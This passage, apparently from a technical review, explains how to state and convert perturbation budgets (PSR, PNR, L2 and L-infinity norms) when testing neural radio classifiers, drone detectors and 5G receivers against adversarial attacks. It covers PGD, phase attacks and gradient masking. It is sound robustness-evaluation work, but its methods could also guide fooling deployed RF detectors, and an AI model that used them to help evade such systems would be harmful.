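An example of 128 complex samples with an average power of 1 has an energy of 128. At an SNR of 10 dB, the signal power is 10 times the noise power, so the noise power is 1/11, or 0.091, and the signal power is 0.909. A PNR of 0 dB limits the perturbation to the same power as the noise, 0.091. Over 128 samples that is an energy of 11.6, and the L2 bound is its square root, about 3.4. The PSR is 0.091/0.909 = 0.1, or −10 dB. If the example were scaled to unit energy, the bound would be 0.30, but both ratios would stay the same.

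At an SNR of −10 dB, signal and noise swap places:

| | SNR 10 dB | SNR −10 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Signal power | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Noise power | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| Perturbation power at 0 dB PNR | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| L2 bound | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| PSR | −10 dB | +10 dB |
| Perturbation relative to the stored example | −10.4 dB | −0.4 dB |

At the lower SNR, a perturbation that counts as "imperceptible" has ten times the signal's power. Its power relative to the stored example is only −0.4 dB, and someone who makes that comparison may not realise that the signal is a small part of the example.

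### Where conversions go wrong

The simplest mistake is to count real numbers where the power refers to complex samples. In the example above, multiplying the noise power of 0.091 by 256 gives a bound of 4.8 and an attack 3 dB too strong. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, avoid the ambiguity by stating their count. They attack neural networks that recover the data in a 5G signal, and their input has 2 antennas × 14 time slots × 128 frequencies = 3,584 complex values. With a signal power of 1 per value, they set

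$$\epsilon^2 = 3584 \times 10^{\text{PSR}_{\text{dB}}/10}$$

which gives an L2 bound of about 6 at −20 dB.

They also state that their PSR leaves noise out of the signal power. Many papers instead divide by the energy of the recorded input, which includes the noise. This makes the perturbation look weaker by only 0.4 dB at an SNR of 10 dB, but by 3 dB at 0 dB and by 10.4 dB at −10 dB, where the choice can dominate the result.

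PNR has a similar problem when there is more than one kind of noise. In their distillation paper, Zhang and colleagues also use a dataset that contains Gaussian noise and impulsive noise of equal power. They calculate PNR using only one of the two, and note that the ratio to the total noise is 3 dB lower.

A budget can be set for each example or for an average. The distillation paper scales ε to each input. A universal perturbation has one fixed size, so Zhang and colleagues, in their work on the rejection defence, used the average norm of the training examples instead of each input's own norm. An input with a quarter of the average energy then has a PSR 6 dB above the stated one. If the attack succeeds mainly on such inputs, the stated PSR understates the relative power it needs. The difference disappears when every stored example has the same energy.

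Some papers count energy per symbol instead of power per sample. Flowers and colleagues set the signal's energy per symbol to 1 and use 8 samples per symbol, so the average power per sample is 1/8. For a perturbation 10 dB below the signal, their formula gives a shift of 0.079 in each I and Q value. A tester who applies the same 0.079 shift to a dataset with an average power of 1 runs an attack 9 dB weaker than theirs.

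Papers also differ in the sign and even the name of the ratio. Flowers and colleagues quote the ratio of signal to perturbation, so their 10 dB is a PSR of −10 dB. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) attack networks that recognise people and their movements from Wi-Fi signals. They express budgets as an "SNR" in which the perturbation is the noise, so 40 dB is their weakest attack and 5 dB their strongest.

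They also subtract the mean amplitude at each frequency and divide by the standard deviation before measuring the ratio, so the ratio compares the perturbation with the signal's variation rather than its power. If the amplitude at one frequency averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, a PSR of −10 dB on the processed input is about −30 dB relative to the amplitudes the receiver measured. Neither figure directly measures what an attacker would have to transmit.

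Power at the transmitter differs from power at the receiver. *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker that interferes while a phone measures its channel from a known pilot signal. The phone compresses the measurement with a neural network and reports it to the base station. Zhai and colleagues limit the attacker to a share of the energy that the base station transmits, and treat the interference that reaches the phone as an outcome. At a transmit PSR of −4 dB, the error in the channel that the base station reconstructed had 1.2 times the energy of the channel. Gaussian interference with the same transmit budget left an error of only 9%.

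A budget set at the transmitter helps show what equipment the attacker needs, but it doesn't account for path loss. If the attacker's signal loses 10 dB less on the way to the phone than the base station's does, a transmit PSR of −4 dB becomes +6 dB at the phone. Saini and colleagues instead set the perturbation's power at the receiving antennas, but they take their signal power of 1 from the transmitted symbols. The PSR at the receiver therefore matches the stated PSR only if the simulated channel leaves the signal's power unchanged. If the signal fades by 6 dB, the PSR at the receiver is 6 dB higher than stated.

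### The same ratio over a longer window

Even a correctly converted PSR doesn't make results comparable between networks that take different lengths of signal as input. Flowers and colleagues trained three copies of one network on simulated signals of five modulations, using windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, the longer windows gave higher accuracy at every SNR from 0 to 20 dB. They then attacked all three networks using FGSM with direct access to the input.

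The 512-sample network remained the most accurate only while the perturbation was extremely weak. Once the signal was less than 55 dB above the perturbation, the 256-sample network was more accurate. Below 15 dB, the original ranking had reversed, with the 128-sample network the most accurate and the 512-sample network the least.

The effect that Goodfellow and colleagues described for a weighted sum seems the better explanation for the reversal, because a window four times as long gives the attacker four times as many values to adjust. Flowers and colleagues explain instead that a longer window lets in more of the attacker's energy. At a fixed PSR, four times as many samples do carry four times the perturbation energy and twice the L2 norm, but the signal's energy grows by the same factor as the perturbation's, so energy alone can't explain the reversal.

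The experiment used a single-step attack on one network design, so the crossing points at 55 and 15 dB may differ for other systems. The comparison also depends on whether the tester fixes the L2 bound or the PSR. With the same L2 bound for all three networks, the attack on the 512-sample network would have a quarter of the power per sample, a PSR 6 dB lower, and the longer window would look more robust. A fixed PSR is fairer when the question is about an attacker's transmitter, because a transmitter that runs continuously delivers more energy over a longer window.

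### Budgets in recent papers

The budgets in several papers from 2025 and 2026 differ widely when converted to PSR. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026), for example, limits the change in each I and Q value to 0.16, so its PSR depends on how the stored signals are scaled.

| Source | Network's task | Stated budget | PSR | Basis of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
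| Ma and colleagues, untargeted | Identifying transmitters | PSR −58 to −30 dB | −58 to −30 dB | Processed spectrogram |
| Ma and colleagues, universal | Identifying transmitters | PSR −40 to −15 dB | −40 to −15 dB | Processed spectrogram |
| Zhang and colleagues, distillation | Classifying modulation | PNR −30 to −10 dB at SNR 10 dB | −40 to −20 dB | Signal without noise, each example |
| Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | Sensing people through Wi-Fi | "SNR" of 40, 20, 10 and 5 dB | −40, −20, −10 and −5 dB | Standardised amplitudes |
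| *Dual-Domain Constraints* | Classifying modulation | PSR −20 dB at SNR 18 dB | −20 dB | As stated in the paper |
| *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method* | Classifying modulation | L∞ of 0.16 at SNR 10 dB | At most −12.5 dB if average power is 1 | Depends on scaling |
| Zhang and colleagues, rejection | Classifying modulation | PNR 0 dB at SNR 10 dB | −10 dB | Signal without noise, average norm |
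| Zhai and colleagues | Reporting a phone's channel | Transmit PSR −4 dB | Depends on the attacker's channel | Transmitted energy |

The stated ratios run from −58 to −4 dB, a factor of about 250,000 in power. Some of this range reflects real differences between attacks. Ma and colleagues needed far more power to make their convolutional network attribute packets to one chosen device than to cause any error. At −30 dB, the untargeted attack cut the network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%, while the targeted attack made it attribute only 21.3% of packets to the chosen device. At −5 dB, that share rose to 98.9%.

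Their lowest figures should be read with some caution. They report that PGD fooled this network on 96.2% of packets at −54 dB, slightly more often than at −30 dB, although they also say that success rises with power. Either the attack had already reached its maximum success rate at −54 dB or one of the figures is a misprint. They add that a higher PSR requires more transmit power, which is true in general, but a ratio computed on a processed spectrogram doesn't show how much more.

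The choice of budget can determine whether a paper reports a network as safe or badly broken. On one of Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's activity-recognition datasets, attacks with full knowledge of the network had a mean success rate of 3% at a PSR of −40 dB, 35% at −20 dB and 65% at −5 dB. A curve of success rate over a range of PSRs, reported with the SNR, window length and formula for ε, lets readers find the result for the attacker they have in mind.

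## Checking whether an image-style norm misstates robustness

Many papers on signal networks state the budget as image benchmarks do, with an L∞ limit ε on every I and Q value. That limit is still standard in image research. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, scores classifiers of photographs under changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. A limit made for pixels can give a partly false picture of a radio network's robustness. Some of the distortion disappears once the tester converts ε to a power ratio, some depends on the network, and some affects the L2 norm just as much.

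### The same ε on different scales

A limit of ε on separate I and Q values lets each complex sample move by up to √2 ε, so the perturbation's average power is at most 2ε². For a signal of average power S,

$$\text{PSR} \le \frac{2\epsilon^2}{S}$$

FGSM reaches this maximum because it changes every value by the full ε. At an average signal power of 1, the familiar ε of 8/255 gives a PSR of about −27 dB. With the unit-energy scaling that O'Shea and West describe, S is 1/128 and the same ε gives −6 dB, so the perturbation has 128 times as much power relative to the signal.

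| ε on each I and Q value | PSR if average power is 1 | PSR if 128 samples have a total energy of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | −40 dB | −19 dB |
| 0.025 | −29 dB | −8 dB |
| 8/255 | −27 dB | −6 dB |
| 0.1 | −17 dB | +4 dB |

A difference of this size can decide whether a defence looks impressive. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that deletes the sample positions that most mislead the network under attack, then retrains the network on the rest. The paper reports tests on RML2016.10a with ε from 0.025 to 0.1, in which the defence raised accuracy under PGD by about 34% at ε = 0.1. Depending on the scaling, an ε of 0.1 allows a perturbation with a fiftieth of the signal's power or 2.6 times its power.

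In their distillation paper, Zhang and colleagues report a gain of about 13% over ordinary adversarial training (training on attacked examples) under PGD at a PNR of −10 dB. The PNR places that attack on a power scale, whereas ε alone is not enough to tell which of the two defences faced the stronger attack.

The conversion also gives only an upper limit on the perturbation's power. Dong and colleagues' PGD takes 10 steps of 0.001 from a random start at most 0.3ε away from the clean signal. At ε = 0.1, it can change a value by no more than 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04, which keeps the power at least 8 dB below the limit calculated from ε. Measuring the power of the perturbations that the attack actually produced is safer.

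Yang and Sahay (2025), in *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification*, do this. They run FGSM with an L∞ bound but measure the perturbation's power and report a PNR. (They compare it with the received power, noise included, so their stated PNR is 3 dB too low at an SNR of 0 dB.)

Image attacks also keep the altered input between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues, Owfi and colleagues, and *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* all include this limit in an attack formula for I/Q data. But I and Q values are negative about half the time. If the code does clip them at 0, the QPSK samples 1+j, −1+j, −1−j and 1−j become 1+j, j, 0 and 1. That change has an energy of 4 and the signal's energy is 8, so the PSR is −3 dB before the attack adds anything. Shifting and shrinking the data to fit the range avoids the clipping,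 but it adds a constant offset that the tester has to subtract before measuring S.

Comparing values of ε between radio and images is even less meaningful. Flowers and colleagues' FGSM attack at −10 dB has an ε of 0.079, more than ten times the 0.007 in Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, a photograph of a panda. Flowers and colleagues warn against concluding that the radio network is ten times harder to fool, because the tasks are very different and the panda image has at least 196,608 input values, compared with 256 for the signal.

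If the average weights were equal, the panda perturbation would change Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum 68 times as much as the radio perturbation would. The radio perturbation's ε of 0.079 also depends on how the input is scaled. Flowers and colleagues' network rescales every input to an average power of 1, which makes the same perturbation's ε about 0.22.

### How each norm spends the same power

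Suppose the tester has converted everything to power. The two norms still differ in how an attack distributes that power over the input. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the n input values. A small perturbation raises the loss by about g·δ, the sum of the products g_i δ_i. An L2 attack of length ρ follows the gradient, while an L∞ attack follows only its sign:

$$\delta = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \;\text{ raises the loss by }\; \rho\,\|g\|_2$$

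$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g) \;\text{ raises the loss by }\; \epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

Here ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. The sign perturbation has an L2 norm of ε√n, so the two attacks have equal power when ε = ρ/√n. Putting this value into the second line and dividing by the first gives the fraction of the L2 attack's effect that the L∞ attack achieves:

$$\eta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2}$$

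This fraction is 1 if all entries of the gradient have the same size and less than 1 otherwise. To match the L2 attack, the L∞ attack needs 1/η² times the power.

If the entries follow a Gaussian distribution, their average magnitude is √(2/π), or 0.80, times their root mean square. The L∞ attack achieves 0.80 of the effect, equivalent to a 2 dB reduction in power. Suppose instead that 16 of the 256 entries have the same magnitude a and the others are close to zero. The L1 norm is 16a and the L2 norm is 4a, so η = 16a/(16 × 4a) = 0.25, equivalent to a 12 dB reduction. The attack puts 15/16 of its power into values that hardly affect the loss. More steps wouldn't recover the 12 dB when the loss is linear, because the sign perturbation is already the best one within the L∞ bound.

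(If the other entries are exactly zero, FGSM leaves those values alone, since the sign of zero is zero. It then wastes nothing, although a tester who computes the power from ε instead of measuring it will still overstate it by 12 dB.)

Radio networks may well have concentrated gradients. Flowers and colleagues give a BPSK example in which the perturbation was most prominent around the symbol positions, which come once every 8 samples, and suggest that the network had learned some notion of timing. If a network relied on only one sample in eight, η would be √(1/8), or 0.35, and an L∞ attack would lose 9 dB. An L∞ attack would also be weakened against a classifier that depends mainly on a short preamble within a longer window.

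The L∞ attack's loss also depends on the form of the input. Suppose a network responds to a single frequency. In I/Q samples, the gradient is a steady rotation spread over the whole window, η is 0.90, and the L∞ attack loses about 1 dB. If the network received frequency values instead, the same gradient would sit in a single complex number and the attack would lose at least 21 dB. The L2 attack would be equally strong in both cases.

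*Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* (2019) seems to point the other way. It notes that an L∞ limit allows perturbations with a large L2 norm, and its defence for images helped less against L∞ attacks than against L2 attacks. The two results are compatible because one compares the norms at the same numerical ε and the other at the same power. At the same ε, an L∞ bound permits up to n times the energy of an L2 bound, so it is the harder test. At the same power, the L∞ attack can at best equal the L2 attack, as long as the loss is close to linear.

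An L∞ test therefore overstates robustness by only a decibel or two when the tester reports the measured power and the gradient is spread evenly. With a concentrated gradient, the overstatement can exceed 10 dB. A tester can tell which case applies by computing η for a few hundred test signals, which takes one gradient each. This estimate assumes small perturbations. The gradient changes over the course of larger ones, so running both attacks at the same PSR is a more reliable check.

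Even a perfect L∞ result guarantees little about robustness under L2. A network that withstands every change of up to ε per value also withstands every perturbation with an L2 norm of ε. But for an input of 256 values, that perturbation has 24 dB less energy than the strongest one the L∞ bound allows.

### Phase, rotation and complex norms

A limit on separate I and Q values also makes the result depend on the carrier's phase, which is usually arbitrary at the receiver. In the I/Q plane, the allowed perturbations form a square around each sample, with corners √2 ε from the centre and the middle of each side ε away. If the transmitter moves an eighth of a wavelength further away, the received signal rotates by 45 degrees, and a perturbation that reached a corner falls outside the square when rotated with it.

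For one sample whose gradient makes an angle φ with the I axis, η is (|cos φ| + |sin φ|)/√2. It is 1 when the gradient lies on a diagonal and 0.71 when it lies along either axis, a difference of 3 dB. Along an axis, FGSM puts half its power into the component that doesn't affect the loss. When phases are random, the average drop in η is only about 1 dB, so the problem mainly affects datasets whose signals share a phase.

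Limiting the magnitude of each complex sample removes the dependence on phase. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Perturbing the Phase*, define a complex L∞ norm for this purpose:

$$\|z\|_\infty = \max_j |z_j|$$

Limiting the magnitude of the change to each complex sample to ε, instead of limiting I and Q separately, makes the set of allowed changes a disc rather than a square. The complex version of FGSM moves each sample by ε in the direction of its own gradient, using half the power of an attack that shifts I and Q by ε each.

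Eilers and colleagues also separate phase from magnitude. Their Phase Attack turns each sample around the origin without changing its magnitude, and their Magnitude Attack does the opposite. Because ε limits the straight-line distance between the old and new positions, a sample x can turn by at most

$$2\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2|x|}\right)$$

With ε = 0.1, a sample of magnitude 1 can turn by up to 5.7 degrees and a sample of magnitude 0.1 by up to 60 degrees. Samples with a magnitude of ε/2 or less can turn by any angle. For larger samples, the attack uses the gradient to determine whether turning clockwise or anticlockwise raises the loss, then turns each one as far as allowed in that direction.

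They tested the attacks on satellite radar images and prostate MRI scans, both of which contain complex values, using two network designs in real-valued and complex-valued versions. With a single step, Phase Attacks did less damage than attacks that could change both phase and magnitude, but with many steps they did more. On the radar images, many-step Phase Attacks reduced every network's score to zero at an ε of 0.01 or higher, which the unrestricted attacks did not do at any strength tested. Magnitude Attacks were generally the weakest.

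The unrestricted attacker can use every Phase Attack, so its best perturbation must be at least as strong as the best Phase Attack. Eilers and colleagues suggest that the restriction helps the search find a good perturbation. That is plausible, and would mean that the unrestricted attack overstated these networks' robustness. Another possible explanation is that their update rule, as printed, keeps each step within ε of the current point instead of the clean input, so the total change could exceed ε. This may be only a misprint.

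The experiment used images, and a modulation classifier may react differently, especially because schemes such as QPSK carry all their information in the phase. Still, a Phase Attack is easy to add to a radio test. It leaves the power of every sample unchanged, so a detector that measures only power can't detect it. It suits an attacker with direct access or a sender that alters its own signal, because a separate emitter would have to match the phase of each sample on arrival.

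Phase also exposes a weakness of the L2 norm. Rotating a whole signal by an angle θ adds the perturbation (e^{jθ} − 1)x, which has a PSR of

$$4\sin^2(\theta/2)$$

Rotating a signal's phase by 45 degrees produces a perturbation with 0.59 times the signal's power, or −2.3 dB, which is much larger than most published budgets allow. Yet a rotated QPSK signal is still QPSK, and receivers routinely receive signals rotated this much. A budget of −20 dB would allow a rotation of only 5.7 degrees.

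Small errors in the receiver's frequency produce an even higher PSR. Flowers and colleagues included errors of up to 1% of the sampling rate in one of their training sets. Over 128 samples, a 1% error rotates the signal's phase by 1.28 full turns. If the signal has constant power, the difference from the original has a PSR of about +2.4 dB.

L2 can also be too permissive. At 8 samples per symbol, a window of 128 samples holds 16 symbols. Rotating one of 16 QPSK symbols by 45 degrees requires a PSR of about −14 dB, if we ignore the overlap between neighbouring pulses. An 8PSK transmitter could send the resulting sequence, but a QPSK transmitter couldn't. If the classifier then outputs "8PSK", a standard test counts that as an error, even though it is arguably correct.

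Norms can mislead for images in much the same way. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change most of its pixel values without changing anything a viewer cares about. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) measured perturbations with norms and also with PASS, a score for how similar two images look. Nobody views a modulation classifier's input, but a test can apply rotations, delays and frequency errors over the range expected in service and then give the attacker a separate power budget, so that ordinary changes to the signal don't count against it.

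### Spectrogram pixels

Networks that classify spectrograms raise a different problem, because a limit on pixel values allows images that no waveform can produce. To make a spectrogram, software cuts the recording into short frames, multiplies each by a window that fades out towards the edges, computes the strength at every frequency and discards the phase. The frames often overlap, so one sample affects several columns of the image. With an overlap of 75%, a recording of N complex samples, or 2N real numbers, gives about 4N pixels. Waveforms can therefore produce only a small fraction of the possible images, and an attack that adjusts each pixel independently will almost certainly produce an image outside that fraction.

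Some spectrogram images are impossible even when the frames don't overlap. Suppose an attacker wants a frame in which one pixel is bright and all the others are black. Such a frame contains a single frequency, so it must have the same magnitude at every sample, but the widely used Hann window sets the first sample to zero. No waveform can therefore produce this frame, and a real tone always spills into neighbouring pixels.

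Even when some waveform could produce the altered image, discarding the phase makes that waveform harder to recover. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes this problem in radar. Its attack produced an altered image containing only magnitudes, but the inverse transform needs real and imaginary parts. The paper's solution was to keep the two parts separate from the start. An attacker could also guess the phases and build a waveform, but the spectrogram of that waveform may not match the image that fooled the network.

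A change that is invisible in the image may also be easy to notice in the signal. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) rebuilds audio from spectrograms that FGSM has altered imperceptibly, and raises the question of whether a listener would hear the difference. For transmitter identification, *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2023) limits the change to each pixel but reports a PSR, because the clean and altered spectrograms look almost the same. The PSR is better than judging by eye, but like Ma and colleagues' ratios, it doesn't show how much power an attacker would need.

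An image-style norm can misstate robustness partly because most spectrograms use a decibel scale. If pixel values from 0 to 1 cover 60 dB, a shift of 8/255 is 1.9 dB, which raises the power at that point by about half. Making this change to a pixel 40 dB above the noise level takes 10,000 times as much power as making it to a pixel at the noise level, but both changes count equally toward the pixel limit.

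*Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) calls direct access to the classifier's input "logical access" and contrasts it with "physical access", in which the attacker can act only through the sensor. A limit on pixel changes makes sense for logical access, for example when a malicious application in an open radio access network edits a stored spectrogram.

If an attacker transmits through an antenna, the perturbation should be added to the waveform. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) do this for networks that find drones in spectrograms. They add δ to the I/Q samples, compute the spectrogram of the sum, convert it to decibels, clip it to a fixed range and scale it to between 0 and 1. Gradients can pass back through all of these steps, so the attack can adjust the waveform directly to mislead the detector. The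 perturbation is limited to a PSR of −10 dB, measured on the I/Q samples. Every image the attack considers comes from an actual waveform, although the attacker's hardware may be unable to transmit that waveform accurately.

### Reasons to keep L∞

A decent argument for L∞ is that it makes results easier to compare. Image researchers can compare dozens of networks because all were tested with the same ε on the same pixel range. A radio group testing whether a defence from image research still works may want to start with the original norm. This helps only if the data have a fixed scale, and even then the comparison with image results is loose.

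Convenience is a weaker argument for using L∞, because adapting PGD to L2 takes only a few lines of code to change the step and the projection. Ready-made attack software does make L∞ tests easy. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method*, for example, could run AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, on radio signals.

Papers that explain their choice of norm tend to do so briefly. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) uses L2 to keep the squared error between the clean and altered signals small, which is sensible because that error is the perturbation's energy. Yang and Sahay chose L∞ because it "perturbs each sample" and so moves the signal away from its usual distribution. An L2 attack also changes every value whose gradient isn't zero, but FGSM with an L∞ bound changes all of these values by the same magnitude, even where the change has little effect.

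The best reason to use an L∞ limit is that amplifiers and converters have a maximum amplitude, so a transmitter may need a limit on its peaks as well as on its average power. Software that checks whether each stored value lies within an expected range also imposes something like an L∞ limit. In both cases the limit should come from the equipment or the check, because the ε of 8/255 often used for images has no special meaning there.

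### Does the norm change which network looks best?

Because η depends on the network, the norm could change which network looks more robust. That would matter more to someone choosing between networks than an error of a few decibels that affected them all equally. Suppose that networks A and B are equally confident in the right answer. A's gradient has an L2 norm of 1 and Gaussian entries. B's gradient has an L2 norm of 2, concentrated in 16 of its 256 entries. Under an L2 attack, B is twice as sensitive as A and fails at a quarter of the power. Under an L∞ attack of equal power, the effects are 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 for A and 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 for B, so B looks more robust by 4 dB.

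Results from images suggest that such reversals are uncommon. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* found that better-performing networks generally needed larger perturbations under either norm. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used both types of attack on vision networks that predict brain activity. The results under the two norms had a correlation of 0.97, and the networks' order changed only slightly. But the gradients of these image networks may be spread more evenly than those of a network that relies on a few symbols or a preamble.

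No published radio study seems to have ranked the same networks under both norms at equal power. A ranking made with direct access also might not hold for transmitted attacks. If L2 and L∞ attacks put their power at different frequencies, a receiver's filter could weaken one more than the other, and the attack that is stronger with direct access might be weaker over the air. Yuan and Sahay (2025), in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, also connect a perturbation's effect to where it falls in time and frequency. They study Wi-Fi devices that alter their own transmissions so that an eavesdropper can't identify them. They argue that an eavesdropper whose network uses a time-frequency version of the signal can largely withstand these perturbations, because they are confined to regions that matter little for identification.

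Existing rankings of radio classifiers can't show whether an image-style norm misstates robustness. *Binarized ResNet* (2021) compares several modulation classifiers under FGSM and PGD and concludes that its own is the most robust. One of the networks classified 67.8% of signals correctly under FGSM and 77.7% under PGD. With the same budget, PGD, which takes many steps, should lower accuracy at least as much as single-step FGSM. The PGD attack was therefore probably either too weak or run with a smaller budget, which would make a ranking based on it doubtful under any norm.

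The choice of attack can also change which network ranks as more robust, even when the norm stays the same. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, one image network was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than another under 100-step PGD but 0.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack, with the same L∞ limit. The 0.7-point gap is only 7 of the 1,000 test images, so it may be due to chance.

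The missing radio experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could attack several published classifiers on one dataset with a known scale, using L2 and L∞ versions of the same many-step method, and plot each classifier's accuracy against the measured PSR. Repeating the comparison with different random starts would show how much the order of the classifiers changes by chance. Reporting η for each network would show whether the linear estimate predicts the reversals.

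## Finding the worst case within the budget

Once a tester has fixed the budget, the result depends on how well the attack searches within it. An attack that fools the network shows that a harmful perturbation exists, but when an attack fails, a better search might still have found one. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack can make a vulnerable network look robust.

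### Gaussian noise as a baseline

An attack that does no more damage than Gaussian noise of the same power is probably faulty. Flowers and colleagues' FGSM attack passes this check because it had an 8 dB advantage over noise and did more damage than noise even at a PSR of −30 dB.

If the loss were linear, the gap would be much larger. Noise has a random direction, so it would typically change the loss less than the best perturbation by a factor of √n, where n is the number of input values. For 256 values, that is a factor of 16, or 24 dB. The gap is only 8 dB partly because strong noise also hides the signal, which the linear estimate ignores. A single FGSM step is also a crude search, so a stronger attack might have widened the gap.

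### PGD with an L2 bound

PGD searches more thoroughly. Under an L2 bound, it computes the gradient at x + δ, scales it to length 1, adds a small multiple of it to δ, and shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. It repeats this until the network's answer is wrong. After a fixed number of steps without success, it restarts from a new random δ.

The network counts as correct on a signal only if every restart of the attack fails. The steps also have to be long enough for the attack to explore the allowed region. Forty steps of ε/10 add up to 4ε, twice the distance across that region.

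In their distillation paper, Zhang and colleagues use a variant that starts once, from the clean signal, and rescales δ to exactly ε after every step. This holds the PNR fixed, but it can miss a weaker perturbation that would have worked. That can happen because more perturbation power doesn't always help the attack, as Flowers and colleagues saw with one QAM16 signal. A perturbation that works at one budget should therefore count as a success at every larger budget.

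Zhang and colleagues also add a multiple of the raw gradient at each step, without first scaling the gradient to length 1. The average gradient norm was 0.066 for a normally trained network and 0.015 for their distilled one. With the same multiplier, each step changes the perturbation's direction less on the distilled network, so part of that network's apparent robustness could come from a less thorough search.

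Zhang and colleagues' results still show how much the choice of attack matters. The table gives approximate accuracy at a PNR of −10 dB and an SNR of 10 dB. For adversarial training, they generated attacked examples with three-step PGD and weighted them and clean examples equally.

| Training method | One L2 gradient step | PGD | PGD computed on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55% | 37% | 63% |
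| Adversarial training | 58% | 51% | Not reported |
| Distillation | 72% | 63% | 80% |

The single-step attack overstated the accuracy of all three networks and understated the benefit of distillation over normal training, which it measured as 17 percentage points instead of 26. A weak attack can therefore distort a comparison in either direction. A network trained on three-step PGD should be tested with many more steps and with other types of attack.

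### Gradients through preprocessing

The attack needs the gradient with respect to the signal that the attacker can change, and that signal often goes through some processing before it reaches the network. Flowers and colleagues' classifier, for example, rescales every input to an average power of 1. Let u = x/r be the rescaled signal, where r is the root-mean-square magnitude of x. The chain rule gives

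$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{r}\left(\nabla_u L - \frac{u\cdot\nabla_u L}{\|u\|_2^2}\,u\right)$$

The second term removes the part of the gradient that points along the signal, because making the whole signal stronger has no effect after rescaling. If a quarter of the gradient's energy lies in that direction, an attack that omits this term needs about a third more power for the same effect. The simplest remedy is to include the rescaling in the model, so that the software differentiates through it automatically.

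Other preprocessing can waste more of the attacker's power. *Gradient-based Adversarial Deep Modulation Classification with Data-driven Subsampling* (Yi and El Gamal, 2021) studies a receiver that keeps only a selected subset of the samples. The attacker has to assume a selection method before it can compute a gradient. If the receiver discards half the samples and the attacker spreads its power evenly over all of them, half of that power is wasted. A worst-case test should tell the attacker which samples the receiver keeps.

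### Masked gradients and adaptive attacks

Some defences make a network's gradient useless to an attacker but leave the network vulnerable, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose a receiver rounds every I and Q value to the nearest 0.01. The rounding function's slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so the software returns a gradient of zero. FGSM then changes nothing, and the measured accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy. Yet a perturbation of 0.1 per value would pass through the rounding almost intact. To find such a perturbation, the tester can keep the rounding when running the network and ignore it when computing the gradient. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around a particular defence.

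Gradient masking can occur without any special defence when a network is very confident. The usual loss becomes almost flat as the probability of the true class approaches 1, and the computer may round the gradient to zero. Flowers and colleagues plot the network's raw score for the true class minus its highest raw score for any other class, which avoids this problem. This difference is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, and an attack can minimise it directly.

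Several results should make a tester suspect masking or a faulty attack:

- A single step does more damage than many steps.
- Perturbations computed on another network do more damage than those computed on the network under test. Zhang and colleagues' results show the expected order, with the transferred attack the weakest.
- Accuracy stays above zero at very large budgets.

The budget for the last check can be set 3 dB above the energy of the stored example. An attacker can always replace a signal with one of equal energy that the network assigns to another class, and if the two signals are uncorrelated, their difference has twice the energy of either. A competent attack should therefore succeed on every signal at this budget.

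Zhang and colleagues interpret their distilled network's small gradient as a sign that the network is smooth and therefore robust. That may be right, but gradient masking would also produce a small gradient. The order of the attacks in the table is better evidence that their result is real.

A defence can also look strong because the attacker doesn't know about it. In *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021) average the outputs of several networks, some taking I/Q samples and others frequency values. They found that attacks computed for one type of input didn't transfer directly to the other, and designed the ensemble for attackers who can't access its gradients.

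An attacker who knows the ensemble doesn't need to rely on a perturbation transferring from one network to another. The conversion to frequency values is linear, so the gradient of the averaged output with respect to the I/Q samples is easy to compute, and one perturbation can target all the networks at once. Sahay and colleagues argue that such knowledge is rare in wireless systems. Their results apply to the attackers they considered and can't replace a worst-case test.

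### Minimum-norm attacks and the full curve

A PGD run tests whether an attack succeeds at one budget. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, so a single run gives a result for every budget. Sadeghi and Larsson's bisection along one gradient is a simple example. Yi and El Gamal, and also Sahay and colleagues, use the Carlini–Wagner attack against modulation classifiers. It minimises the sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty that remains until the network gives a wrong answer. Sahay and colleagues' formula keeps the limits of 0 and 1 used for images, which rule out negative I and Q values.

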